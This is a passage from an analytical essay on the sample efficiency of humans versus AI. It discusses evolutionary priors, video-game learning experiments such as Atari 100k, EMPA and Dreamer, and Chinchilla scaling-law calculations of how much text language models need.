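Another objection is that evolution has already pretrained the human brain over hundreds of millions of years. A newborn's brain isn't a network with random parameters, so it seems unfair to count a person's training data only from birth.

Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a trained network, at 3 gigabytes against terabytes for a frontier model. The true figure is even smaller. The genome has about 3 billion bases, each holding 2 bits because it is one of four letters, and Zheng and Meister put the total at no more than about 0.8 gigabytes. They estimate that specifying the strength of every connection in the brain would take about 50 terabytes, from 10<sup>14</sup> connections at 5 bits each. Even if the whole genome were used only to specify the brain's wiring, it could store less than a 60,000th of that.

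This rules out a genome that lists connection strengths one by one, but a short set of instructions can build a very large structure. Zheng and Meister point out that the human retina contains many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and that the connections follow the types, so a change to one gene can alter the wiring in the same way at thousands of places. Convolutional networks similarly apply one small set of parameters at every position in an image.

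A genome could therefore hold the brain's architecture, the rules by which its connections change, and the drives that make a baby look at faces or reach for a new toy. Patel accepts much of this and says evolution's contribution is like the settings and training objectives a developer chooses before training starts.

The size of people's evolutionary inheritance in gigabytes doesn't show how much data it replaces, because a few well-chosen assumptions can save an enormous number of examples. But people can't inherit English vocabulary, chemistry or a programming language, which take up much of a language model's training text. Patel adds that evolution wouldn't explain why models need so much data for each new skill even after pretraining.

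In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun calls human intelligence "very specialized", shaped by what was useful for survival, and notes that a $30 gadget can beat most people at chess. If he is right, people should look most efficient on tasks that resemble the world they evolved in. Many video games do, because they contain solid objects, things that fall and creatures that chase the player.

### Video games without the familiar cues

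In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) tested how much players depend on such knowledge. They built a game in which a small figure climbs ladders, avoids spikes and enemies, picks up a key and opens a door. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish quickly, but didn't tell them the goal. They then redrew the game in several ways without changing its layout or rules, and gave each version to 120 new players.

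| Version of the game | Average minutes to finish | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary graphics | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Objects drawn as plain coloured blocks | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Background textured to look like platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 |
| Misleading pictures, such as coins in place of enemies | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| The same textured background, and no two platforms or ladders alike | 7.6 | 14.8 |
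| Decoy blocks everywhere, hiding the real objects | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All of these cues hidden together | 20 | 40 |

With all the cues hidden, players wandered almost at random. The 20-minute figure may be too low, because many people gave up before finishing. Dubey and colleagues had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep them playing. Many said they could solve this version only by memorising it.

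The learning programs of the time couldn't finish this game, so the direct comparison between people and a program used a smaller game. People needed about 3,000 actions with ordinary graphics and 6,500 with disguised graphics. The program, a reinforcement learner with an added reward for curiosity, needed about 4 million actions for either version. The disguise cut the human advantage from about 1,300-fold to about 600-fold.

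That leaves most of the gap, but the disguise was mild. Hiding every cue in the larger game slowed people elevenfold. If it did the same in the small game, they would need about 33,000 actions, still some 120 times fewer than the program. This is a rough extrapolation, and whatever the graphics, players would still have the advantage of knowing that things fall, that the left arrow usually means left and that games have goals. Dubey and colleagues also made a version with reversed gravity and scrambled controls, which they found extremely hard to finish even after playing an earlier version hundreds of times.

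The program also started with some assumptions. It needed nearly twice as many actions when Dubey and colleagues made similar things look different, probably because its convolutional network is built to treat matching patterns alike.

Strong assumptions can also mislead people. In another small game, Dubey and colleagues drew a robot and a princess and hid extra rewards in the empty space around them. Players assumed the princess was the goal, walked straight to her and ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did.

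### A machine with some of the same knowledge

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) tried the reverse experiment in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, building human-like knowledge into a program called EMPA. The program has built-in assumptions that a game contains kinds of objects, that some of them move or chase others, that something happens when two of them touch, and that the player wins or loses when some kind of object runs out. It has 14 types of interaction to choose from, such as one object destroying another or picking it up.

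EMPA isn't given the rules of a new game. With only ten kinds of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10<sup>37</sup> possible games. It scores candidate sets of rules by how well they explain what has happened so far, then uses the best set to simulate the results of its actions and plan ahead. It also tries to bring together objects that haven't yet touched, since those contacts are the most informative.

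Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games. Everyone, human or machine, saw the objects as plain blocks in randomly assigned colours, so pictures of keys and monsters gave no one any help. They scored learning efficiency as:

efficiency = (levels completed / levels in the game) × (levels completed / steps taken)

A player who finishes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 1 × 5/1,000, or 0.005. EMPA's score was within a factor of ten of the human score on 79 of the 90 games, and it beat people on about two-thirds of them. DDQN, an improved version of the DQN program that Lake and colleagues discussed, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 1,000 times less efficient on 45. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, EMPA and the typical person finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps.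 DDQN took 250,000 steps to finish two levels and did not finish the other three within a million.

DDQN is a weak baseline, as Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge. People generally finish these games within 1,000 actions, while DDQN is still moving at random to gather its first experience. EMPA also has two large advantages. It receives a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to learn to recognize them. The games are also written in the same description language that EMPA uses for its candidate rules, so the correct rules are always among the candidates. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether the approach would work in a world that fits its assumptions less well.

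EMPA's success depended on how it explored and planned as well as on its knowledge. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced its deliberate exploration with random moves, it still had all its concepts but failed badly at games that require a long sequence of steps before any reward. When they removed parts of its planning, it couldn't win a single level of some games.

Still, EMPA is the best answer to the argument from the size of the genome. Its built-in assumptions are tiny compared with the parameters of a trained network, yet Tsividis and colleagues estimate that building in such abilities could make learning a thousand times more efficient. Evolution could have encoded something similar in very little space, but it isn't clear that it did, because infants could also learn some of this quickly. Dubey and colleagues note that babies treat objects as connected wholes by about two months,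 group things by similarity at three to five months, and recognise individual objects well only at around 18 to 24 months. The earlier an ability appears in infancy, the more players tended to rely on it. This pattern could reflect inherited abilities, but it could also reflect what infants learn from a few weeks of looking around.

### What remains of premise 1

In games, much of the largest gap arises because people start with a great deal of relevant knowledge and the programs start with almost none. Ratios in the thousands are therefore little evidence of whether the brain has a better learning rule. They do show how much experience such a program needs, which is what matters to a developer who has no easy way to supply the missing knowledge.

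The gap in language is better supported. It is about 100,000-fold in words, and even Patel's generous allowance for the senses leaves it in the hundreds or thousands. The gap disappears only if we count every raw bit from the eye, and blind people learn language without those bits. The main reason to think the true difference in efficiency is smaller is that a frontier model learns much more than any one person. We can't tell from word counts how much smaller it is, because that depends on how well a model can do with only as many words as a child encounters.

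Evolution may well explain much of the remaining gap, but people would still have the advantage. If evolution contributed a compact set of assumptions, drives and learning rules, premise 1 is still true of today's machines. Premise 2 looks weaker, because researchers might find something that fits into less than a gigabyte.

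## Learning a game from a few hours of play

Video games give the clearest record of how sample efficiency has changed, because the games stay the same and researchers count every frame. The record starts with DQN, the DeepMind program that did so poorly at Frostbite. It practised each Atari game for 200 million frames, which is 926 hours at 60 frames a second, or five and a half weeks without a break. The professional tester who set the human scores practised each game for about two hours.

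DQN is a network that estimates from the screen image how much reward will eventually follow each possible action. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes a random one, then corrects its estimates based on what happened, but it never learns to predict what the game will do next. It stores past play to learn from, but makes only one update for every four steps of play, according to *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026).

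### Two hours per game

The Atari 100k test gives a program about as much practice as the tester had. Its 400,000 frames take 1.85 hours to play, one five-hundredth of the playing time DQN was given. *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) describes this as roughly the time a person needs to become reasonably good. The test covers 26 games, and the programs discussed here learn each one separately.

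Points in one game aren't comparable with points in another, so researchers convert them to human-normalised scores:

human-normalised score = (program's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

A score of 0 means the program did no better than random button-pressing, and 1 means it matched the human tester. In Pong, random play loses by 20.7 points on average, and the tester won by 14.6. EfficientZero V2 won by 20.8, so its normalised score is (20.8 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7), or 1.18. The random and human scores are fixed and come from DeepMind's original work on DQN. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026) lists them for every game in the test.

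| Year | Program | Mean score | Median score | Games above the human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | SimPLe | 0.44 | 0.14 | 2 of 26 |
| 2021 | EfficientZero | 1.94 | 1.09 | 14 of 26 |
| 2023 | DreamerV3 | 1.12 | 0.49 | 9 of 25 |
| 2023 | BBF | 2.25 | 0.92 | 12 of 26 |
| 2024 | EfficientZero V2 | 2.43 | 1.29 | 15 of 26 |
| 2025 | Simulus | 1.65 | – | – |
| 2025 | TWISTER | 1.62 | 0.77 | – |

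Most of the figures up to 2024 come from a comparison by Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *EfficientZero V2*, which has no DreamerV3 score for one game. EfficientZero's averages are from *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, the paper that introduced it. (The individual game scores that Wang and colleagues give for EfficientZero V2 actually average 2.68, with a median of 1.23. The difference doesn't change the picture.)

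In two years the median went from a seventh of the human score to slightly above it, with no increase in practice. On Frostbite, DQN did less than a tenth as well as the professional after 926 hours of practice. BBF scored 2,385 points after less than two hours, compared with the professional's 4,335, so it did more than five times as well as DQN with a five-hundredth of the practice. The data needed to reach a fixed level on this game therefore fell by orders of magnitude in under a decade, which counts against premise 2.

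Progress then slowed. The best 2025 average in the table, from *Simulus* (2025), is well below the 2024 record. TWISTER, from *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), set a record only among programs that learn a model of the game but don't use it to search ahead. In November 2026 Feigenbaum and colleagues improved on BBF, scoring 0.96 against its 0.84, but they used a different average, the interquartile mean, which drops the top and bottom quarters of the scores. EfficientZero V2, the 2024 program, probably still leads, since its scores on the individual games give an interquartile mean of about 1.3. The comparison is a little unfair to Feigenbaum and colleagues, who had too little computing power to run their program or BBF at BBF's best setting.

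### How the programs get more from each frame

EfficientZero V2 learns a world model, which is a simulator of the game. One network compresses the screen into a list of numbers describing the current situation. A second network takes that list and a possible action, and predicts the next list and the reward. After each real step, training compares the predicted reward with the actual one, and the predicted list with the one the first network produces from the new screen. The program therefore learns how the game works even from steps on which it scores nothing. DQN learns from rewards alone, which are rare in many games.

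The program then uses the world model to plan. Before each move in an Atari game, it chooses up to eight candidate actions and simulates a total of 16 steps, concentrating on the candidates that look best. It plays the best one, and another network learns to suggest such moves immediately. The search improves these suggestions, which give the next search a better starting point.

Old play is a harder problem. Suppose the program stored a promising position an hour ago and then lost a life through a beginner's mistake. The rewards that followed make the position look worse than it would be for the player the program has since become. EfficientZero V2 deals with this by going back to the stored position and searching again with its current networks. It values each simulated continuation as:

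value = r<sub>1</sub> + γr<sub>2</sub> + … + γ<sup>H−1</sup>r<sub>H</sub> + γ<sup>H</sup>V

Here r<sub>1</sub> to r<sub>H</sub> are the predicted rewards over the next H steps, V is the program's estimate of the total reward after that, and γ, set at 0.997, makes later rewards count slightly less. The average over all the simulated continuations replaces the outdated result. This only works once the world model is reasonably accurate, so the program uses the actual rewards for its first 40,000 training steps. After that, it uses them only for its most recent play.

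The Dreamer programs, developed by Danijar Hafner and others, use a world model to practice rather than to search. Each program plays out sequences of moves inside the model and reinforces the ones that lead to high predicted reward, as it would in the real game. When it plays the real game, it can act without simulating anything first.

BBF shows that planning isn't essential. It doesn't plan with a simulator, although it does train its network to predict its own future representations of the game. Its gains come from using a much larger network and training on stored play far more often. At its best setting, it makes eight updates per step, 32 times as many as DQN. So much training on so little play would normally make a large network overfit, so BBF periodically resets part of the network and penalises large parameters.

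Feigenbaum and colleagues found that a single network with about five times as many parameters as BBF did worse, with an interquartile mean of 0.72. The 0.96 came from averaging the estimates of five networks of the original size, each of which learned from its own samples of past play. Kim and colleagues saw a similar gain from averaging text models. Both gains in efficiency required more computation, with the five Atari networks using about eight times as much as BBF.

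### Where the programs still fail

EfficientZero V2 beats the tester on 15 of the 26 games. Its average normalised score of 2.43, more than twice the tester's, overstates how well it typically plays, because five of those 15 games (Breakout, Demon Attack, Asterix, Krull and Boxing) supply about two-thirds of the total. Its average over the other 21 games is 1.08.

Many of the failures are severe. In Private Eye, a detective searches a town for clues and stolen goods, and points are rare. The human tester scored 69,571, while EfficientZero V2 scored 99.8, barely above the 24.9 that random play earns. In the submarine game Seaquest, EfficientZero V2 scored less than 5% of the human score. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, it scored zero, though the original EfficientZero had averaged 21.8 crossings against the tester's 29.6. A chicken that moves at random almost never gets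 across, so a program can play for its whole two hours without learning that crossing earns a point.

World models don't solve this problem. A program can't plan towards a reward it has never seen, and re-analysing old play helps little if that play contains nothing useful. People start by assuming that a chicken beside a road should cross it. On nine of the 26 games, including Ms. Pac-Man, none of the nine programs that Wang and colleagues compared reached the human score.

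The test also leaves out the games where these failures would be most common. Feigenbaum and colleagues note that its 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory. Researchers working on harder Atari games still allow much more practice. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026), for example, trains its programs for 200 million frames on a set of ten challenging games, as many frames as DQN had. The tester's score isn't a very high standard either. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that some programs with far more training average over 100 times the human baseline but still fall well short of human world records.

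Even so, these programs start with random parameters, while the tester had a lifetime of experience. On 15 games, the program scored higher than the tester after the same amount of play. For those games, premise 1 is false, at least if only real play counts as experience.

### StarCraft and Minecraft

AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program, belongs to the older and more extravagant style of training. It began by imitating 971,000 human games, which at about ten minutes each come to 18 years of play. It then played against versions of itself for 44 days. DeepMind didn't publish the total length of those games, but its technical details allow an estimate. Twelve training setups each took in about 25,000 new steps a second, and a step covered 0.369 seconds of game time on average:

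12 × 25,000 × 0.369 × 44 days × 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 4.2 × 10<sup>11</sup> seconds, or 13,300 years

AlphaStar was thus gaining experience about 110,000 times faster than real time. DeepMind could run as many copies of the game as its computers allowed, so it had little reason to limit how much experience it used. It used 13,300 years' worth, but a more efficient method might have needed much less.

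Minecraft, an open-ended building game, is a better test of whether world models work beyond Atari. Every game takes place in a new, randomly generated world, and getting a diamond requires a long series of actions, from chopping wood to making an iron pickaxe. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) introduced DreamerV3, the first program to find diamonds from scratch without human examples or a staged series of easier tasks. It needed up to 100 million steps, or about 58 days of continuous play at the game's 20 steps a second. Experienced players get a diamond in about 20 minutes, but that figure excludes the time they spent learning the game, so it can't be compared directly with the program's learning time.

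Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a program called Dreamer 4 without any live play. It learned from 2,541 hours of video of paid players, recorded with their mouse and keyboard actions. It first learned to predict the next frames from the preceding frames and actions, then to imitate the players and predict when they would complete a task, such as crafting a tool. Finally, it practised inside its own world model, starting from moments in the recordings and reinforcing actions that led to predicted success.

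Hafner and colleagues then tested the program in the real game, giving it 1,000 attempts of an hour each. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them, made an iron pickaxe in 29%, and obtained a diamond in 0.7%, or about seven attempts. The success rate for diamonds is poor, but OpenAI's earlier program VPT, trained on 270,000 hours of YouTube video, rarely got beyond making sticks. The final stage of practice helped most with the hardest items.

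Dreamer 4's world model learned mostly from video. When Hafner and colleagues kept all the video but supplied the players' actions for only 100 hours of it, the model predicted the effects of actions almost as well as with the full set, reaching 85% of the possible improvement on one measure of image accuracy and all of it on another. It also predicted them fairly well in two parts of the game for which it had video but no actions. If this carries over to the real world, developers could use ordinary video, which is plentiful, and collect only a little data from robots.

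Dreamer 4 also shows why counting only live interaction can mislead. By that count its sample efficiency is infinite, because it learned without any live steps. But it trained on recordings of people who could already play, and those recordings add up to more than a year of full-time work.

### Whether imagined practice counts

Steven Byrnes objected to counting only AlphaZero's games with an outside simulator, and his objection applies to these results too. When EfficientZero appeared in 2021, he compared it to someone who plays a chess program for 15 minutes, just long enough to be sure of the rules, and then sits in a chair for 8,000 years playing against themselves in their head. Saying that this person became good at chess after playing for only 15 minutes would be true but misleading.

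EfficientZero V2's published settings allow a rough estimate of how much simulated play it uses. It makes about one update per real step, each update uses 256 stored positions, and a search from one position simulates 16 steps. Over 100,000 real steps, that comes to about 410 million simulated steps, which would take more than ten months to play at normal speed. DQN used only 50 million real steps, so if simulated steps count in full, EfficientZero V2 uses more practice than DQN did.

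One reply to Byrnes is that the analogy separates real and imagined play too sharply. EfficientZero alternates between them, so real games keep correcting the imagined ones. A chess player who never saw an en passant capture in the first 15 minutes could spend 8,000 years practising a version of chess without it, but one who kept returning to real opponents would eventually meet the move and start using it. Another reply is that people may rehearse too, without noticing. Byrnes doubts this because he suspects the brain can't replay a memory without the person being aware of it.

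For forecasting, the most important reply is that only real interaction is scarce. A program can use imagined games to work out the consequences of what it has already seen, though they add no new facts about the real game. This takes computation, but the amount can be modest, since EfficientZero learned a game in about seven hours on four graphics processors. Real practice can be slow, expensive or dangerous. Wang and colleagues cite a robot hand whose controller needed nearly 100 million interactions to learn to turn objects of different shapes, and point out that even a simulator for everyday housework can be hard to build.

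Byrnes has the stronger argument if the question is whether these programs learn the way people do, since a person who could get that good from two hours of play would do it without ten months of mental rehearsal. But a developer who wants a capable system will gladly run ten months of imagined play, because it takes only a few hours of computing.

The exchange depends on an accurate world model, and errors in the model become errors in the skill. In one test, people completed 14 of 16 simple Minecraft tasks inside Dreamer 4's simulation, but the model's memory covered only the last 9.6 seconds, and objects in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. A world that includes other people, who react and change their minds, would be much harder to model. Software is the easy case because a developer can often run the real program as many times as needed, without a world model.

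## How much text a model needs

A developer can start another game of Atari whenever a program needs more practice, but people write a limited amount of text, and a model's own writing may not add much. For language, the evidence on premise 2 comes from a formula for how model size trades off against the amount of training text, and from contests and experiments since 2023 on how much a model can learn from a fixed amount of text.

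### The Chinchilla formula

Patel's argument about size, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, rests on the Chinchilla scaling law:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues fitted this formula to more than 400 language models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. They wanted to know how to divide a fixed amount of computation between a bigger model and more text.

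The unavoidable loss E is above zero because nobody can fully predict what a writer will write next. The second term is the extra error from having only N parameters, and the third is the extra error from training for a limited number of steps on D tokens.

The original constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the results of about 240 of the models from a published chart and fitted the formula again. They learned that the original fitting program had stopped too early, because it averaged the errors where it should have added them up. The original constants imply that about 70 tokens per parameter is best, although Hoffmann and colleagues gave Chinchilla only 20. The corrected constants give about 20:

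L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N<sup>0.3478</sup> + 2085.43/D<sup>0.3658</sup>

For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the loss comes to 1.8172 + 0.0815 + 0.0752 = 1.9739. The first term, more than nine-tenths of the total, is unavoidable, so a bigger model or more text can only reduce the remaining 0.157.

### What size alone could save

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget who makes the model 1% bigger has to use about 1% less text. The bigger model reduces the second term by α%, and the lost text increases the third by β%. At the best division the two changes cancel out:

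α × A/N<sup>α</sup> = β × B/D<sup>β</sup>

The second term is therefore β/α times the third, which is why infinite size cuts the text needed by the factor given earlier:

(1 + β/α)<sup>1/β</sup>

The corrected constants lower this factor from 8.5 to 7.1. An infinitely large model could match Chinchilla with about 190 billion tokens instead of 1.4 trillion.

Patel was responding to the suggestion that models are inefficient because they are smaller than brains. The brain has about 100 trillion connections, and Patel puts frontier models at roughly 5 trillion parameters. Under the corrected formula, making a compute-optimal model 20 times bigger would reduce the text it needs by only a factor of about four.

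Many models aren't compute-optimal, though. A small model is cheaper to run, so developers often train one on far more text than the formula recommends. Kim and colleagues describe current practice as about 2,000 tokens per parameter, or 100 times the Chinchilla ratio. For the same computation, such a model has a tenth of the optimal number of parameters and ten times the optimal amount of text. Its second term is 10<sup>α</sup> times larger than at the optimum and its third is 10<sup>β</sup> times smaller, so the saving from infinite size becomes

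(1 + (β/α) × 10<sup>α+β</sup>)<sup>1/β</sup>

This gives about 200 with the original constants and 160 with the corrected ones. Both numbers are calculated from the formula, since nobody can train an infinitely large model. Most of the reduction in text wouldn't require one. With the corrected constants, a model about four times as big, trained at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, would reach the same loss with one twenty-third of the text and less than a fifth of the computation.

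A frontier model trains on about 100,000 times as many words as a person takes in. If the model is compute-optimal, making it infinitely large would still leave a gap of more than 10,000-fold. If it was trained on 100 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter, the remaining gap would be about 500- or 600-fold. The lowest estimate of the initial gap that allows for people's other senses is about 300-fold, and in this second case size alone would nearly close it.

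It isn't clear which case describes today's best models. If they have 5 trillion parameters, as Patel guesses, training on 100 trillion tokens would give them 20 tokens per parameter, and the smaller saving would apply.

### Outside the range of the experiments

These calculations extrapolate far beyond the data behind the formula. According to *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026), the models in the reconstructed dataset had at most 16.2 billion parameters and were trained on at most 318 billion tokens, in a single pass. A frontier model trained on 30 trillion tokens uses almost 100 times that maximum amount of text.

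The formula is least reliable for very large models trained on very little text, the case that matters most here. Five of the models in the dataset were trained on fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and some had losses up to 70% higher than other models trained with similar computation. Besiroglu and colleagues left these five out of their fit. A brain that learns from 200 million tokens would be far more extreme, with about 500,000 connections for each token.

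Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found a fault in the formula's structure. It adds the effects of size and text as if neither influenced the other, but in their measurements, increasing both together helped more than the separate effects would predict. They propose a version that raises the sum to a power k:

L = (A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>)<sup>k</sup> + E

When k = 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. In the paper's own training runs, k was about 0.3. Fitted to the smaller runs, the Chinchilla formula predicted the loss of the largest with an average error of 5.2%, compared with 0.7% for the new formula.

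The algebra for the saving doesn't change, because the best way to divide computation still depends only on the sum in brackets. The table shows the saving for five published sets of constants, with the overtrained case at 100 times the optimal number of tokens per parameter.

| Constants | α | β | Saving from the optimum | Saving when overtrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Chinchilla | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 | 200 |
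| Corrected, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 | 160 |
| Another web dataset, C4 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 | 170 |
| New formula, public data | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 | 160 |
| New formula, Videau's own runs | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 | 120 |

The C4 constants come from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023). Patel wrote that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, and the table supports that.

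Small errors in the predicted loss could still greatly change the estimate of how much text a model needs. For a model like Chinchilla, a 2% error would change the estimate about twofold, and a 5% error could change it fifteenfold. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) also reports that models trained on extreme amounts of text keep improving, but more slowly than the formula predicts. If so, overtrained models waste more text than the calculation assumes, and bigger models would reduce the text needed by more than 200-fold.

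A more basic limitation is that the formula was fitted to models trained on each text only once. In those experiments, the number of training steps and the amount of distinct text always rose together, so the fit can't separate their effects. It therefore can't predict how much a very large model would learn from hundreds of passes over a small set of texts.

### Learning more from the same text

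*Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* found that training on the same text up to about four times is nearly as good as training on fresh text, but that later passes add less and less. A developer can therefore use about a quarter of the unique text for the same amount of computation.

Beyond that, the standard method stops working well. When Kim and colleagues trained on only 200 million tokens, making the model ten times bigger lowered the loss by less than 0.1, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. With the much stronger weight decay described earlier, the loss kept falling as models got bigger. The exponent on model size rose to 1.02, three times Chinchilla's 0.34, so the constants in a scaling law depend partly on the training method.

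The 5.17-fold saving in text was an extrapolation. The largest saving measured directly was 3.75-fold, from five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. The gains looked similar at up to 1.6 billion tokens, but that is still far less text than frontier models are trained on.

Running several models and averaging their predictions takes a lot of computation, so Kim and colleagues also had eight models generate text and trained a single model on that text and the original text. The single model was an eighth of the total size and kept 83% of the improvement. In another experiment, they gave an existing model further training in mathematics. Eight copies trained on 4 billion tokens averaged 40.6% on three mathematics tests, compared with 39.2% for a model trained in the usual way on 73 billion.

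*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) uses extra computation to write new text. As *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) explains, the method finds pairs of related documents in the training text, such as a research paper and the code that implements it. It trains a model to write one document of a pair from the other, then applies that model to the whole collection. The new documents are more than paraphrases, because they capture connections between documents. Ordinary pretraining misses these connections because it learns from each document separately. The method improved a model with 3 billion parameters, trained on up to a trillion tokens, over a comparison that used the same computation, so extra computation can't explain the improvement. This test was also much larger than Kim and colleagues'.

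The BabyLM Challenge, an annual academic contest that began in 2023, comes closest to testing what a model can learn from the amount of language a child hears. Its main track allows 100 million words, roughly what a child has heard by age 12 or 13, and a smaller track allows 10 million. The first year's winning design scored higher on the contest's tests of grammar and language understanding than models trained on trillions of words. Many entrants tried presenting easy text before hard text, but this mostly didn't help. In the second year, the organisers found that entries using more computation tended to score higher.

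BabyLM shows that a model can learn a good deal of grammar from as many words as a child encounters. This is a counterexample to premise 1, but only for part of what a 12-year-old can do with language. A 12-year-old can also follow a complicated story, argue, and explain a game to a friend, which the contest doesn't test well.

The largest gains of 2026 come from Slowrun, a contest that allows 100 million tokens of training text and unlimited computation. In March, Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) reported a tenfold gain in data efficiency after a few weeks. A group of models with 18 billion parameters in total had matched the performance that a standard model would need a billion tokens to reach.

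In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) raised the gain to 12.9-fold. They trained a few models for hundreds of passes through the text, in short cycles. Each cycle started with large adjustments to the parameters, which pushed the model towards a different solution, and ended with small ones, which let it settle. They saved a copy at the end of every cycle. After the first few cycles, each new copy learned from the previous copy's predictions as well as from the text. They then averaged the copies' predictions, using held-out text to decide how much weight to give each copy.

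Most of the gain came before these refinements. Averaging eight separately trained models, each given 32 passes over the text, already gave a tenfold improvement. The new method raised this to about twelvefold with the same total of 256 passes, and to only 12.9-fold with 960. In those 960 passes the models processed 96 billion tokens, about 75 times the 1.3 billion fresh tokens that this repetition replaced. The models were also still weak, and the best combination got 49% on a set of easy school science questions.

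If the 12.9-fold gain carried over to frontier models, it would cut the 100,000-fold gap in words to about 8,000-fold, but nobody has shown that it does. We also can't multiply the gain by the 160-fold or 200-fold saving from size, because the Slowrun models are already very large for the amount of text they train on. Each has 18 parameters per token.

The same methods work on other kinds of data. *Towards Universal Data-Efficient Pretraining* (Satheesh, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) used them to match models trained on up to 56 times more unique data for molecules and 24 times more for DNA and crystal structures. Each baseline was an established training recipe for its field, and these recipes may have had more room for improvement than those for text.

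Vegesna, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *Quadrillion-parameter transformers and how to train them*, argue that models are far too small for the amount of text they use. They extend the Chinchilla formula to repeated text:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/(UR)<sup>β</sup> + P(R − 1)<sup>δ</sup>(N/U<sup>γ</sup>)<sup>κ</sup> − F/(N<sup>ν</sup>U<sup>ε</sup>R<sup>ρ</sup>) × (1 − 1/M)<sup>μ</sup>

U is the number of unique tokens, R the number of passes and M the number of models whose predictions are averaged. The term with P represents the harm from overfitting, which is zero for a single pass and grows with more passes and bigger models. The last term represents the benefit of averaging, which is zero for a single model. The other capital and Greek letters are fitted constants.

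For 5 trillion tokens and 10<sup>29</sup> operations, the extended formula gives nearly two quadrillion parameters, about 7,000 times as many as Chinchilla's formula. Training a model that large would take some 13,000 times as much computation as training a Chinchilla-style model on the same text. This is an enormous extrapolation, but Patel's argument about size doesn't rule it out, since larger models might save more text when developers also repeat the text, prevent overfitting and average several models. The gains measured so far are around tenfold, which still leaves a gap in words of thousands of times.

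### Cheaper training and thriftier learning

Many of the best-known figures for progress in AI training measure compute efficiency, and some of that progress made sample efficiency worse. The clearest case is Chinchilla, which used the same computation as Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, but had a quarter of the parameters and was trained on more than four times the text. It did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests. By the corrected formula, a compute-optimal model could match Gopher's loss with half the computation but would need about three times the text.

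Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, analysed 231 models tested on standard collections of text between 2012 and 2023. They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. They model a better algorithm as equivalent to extra text ("effective data") or a bigger model ("effective parameters"). The eight-month figure combines the two, so it doesn't measure how quickly the need for text fell. They also note that earlier work on image recognition found most progress there had saved computation rather than data.

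Even as a measure of compute efficiency, the figure is uncertain. A review by the research group Epoch AI found estimates for pretraining ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. The review also describes experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) that traced most of the measured gains to two changes. One was the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. The other was the Chinchilla rule itself, which saves computation by using more text for each parameter.

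Companies report large savings too. Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes matching the base version of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading open model, with about a fiftieth of the computation. Since computation is model size times text, the saving could come from a smaller model, less text or both.

A 2026 experiment measured the effects of better text and better models separately. The researchers trained small models using a representative recipe and text collection from each year between 2019 and 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, and the collections from OpenWebText to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. On ten fairly easy benchmarks, the newest text reduced the computation needed for a given score 12.0-fold, while the newest recipe reduced it 3.7-fold.

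We can roughly convert both numbers into savings in text. A compute-optimal developer splits a saving about equally between parameters and tokens, so the saving in text is approximately the square root of each number, or about 3.5-fold from better text and 1.9-fold from better recipes. Better text does reduce the number of tokens a developer needs, but it doesn't make the model better at learning. By this estimate, the learning method itself improved by about 11% a year. However, much of the work on recipes was meant to make far larger training runs possible, and the experiment couldn't detect that benefit because it stopped at 10<sup>19</sup> operations.

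The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a model to a fixed loss as fast as possible, suggests a higher rate. One analysis compared its records with the original GPT-2 and estimated that compute efficiency improved about 1.6-fold a year from 2019 to 2026. The contest keeps model size roughly constant, so much of the compute saving probably comes from training on less text. Some of the techniques may work only at that size.

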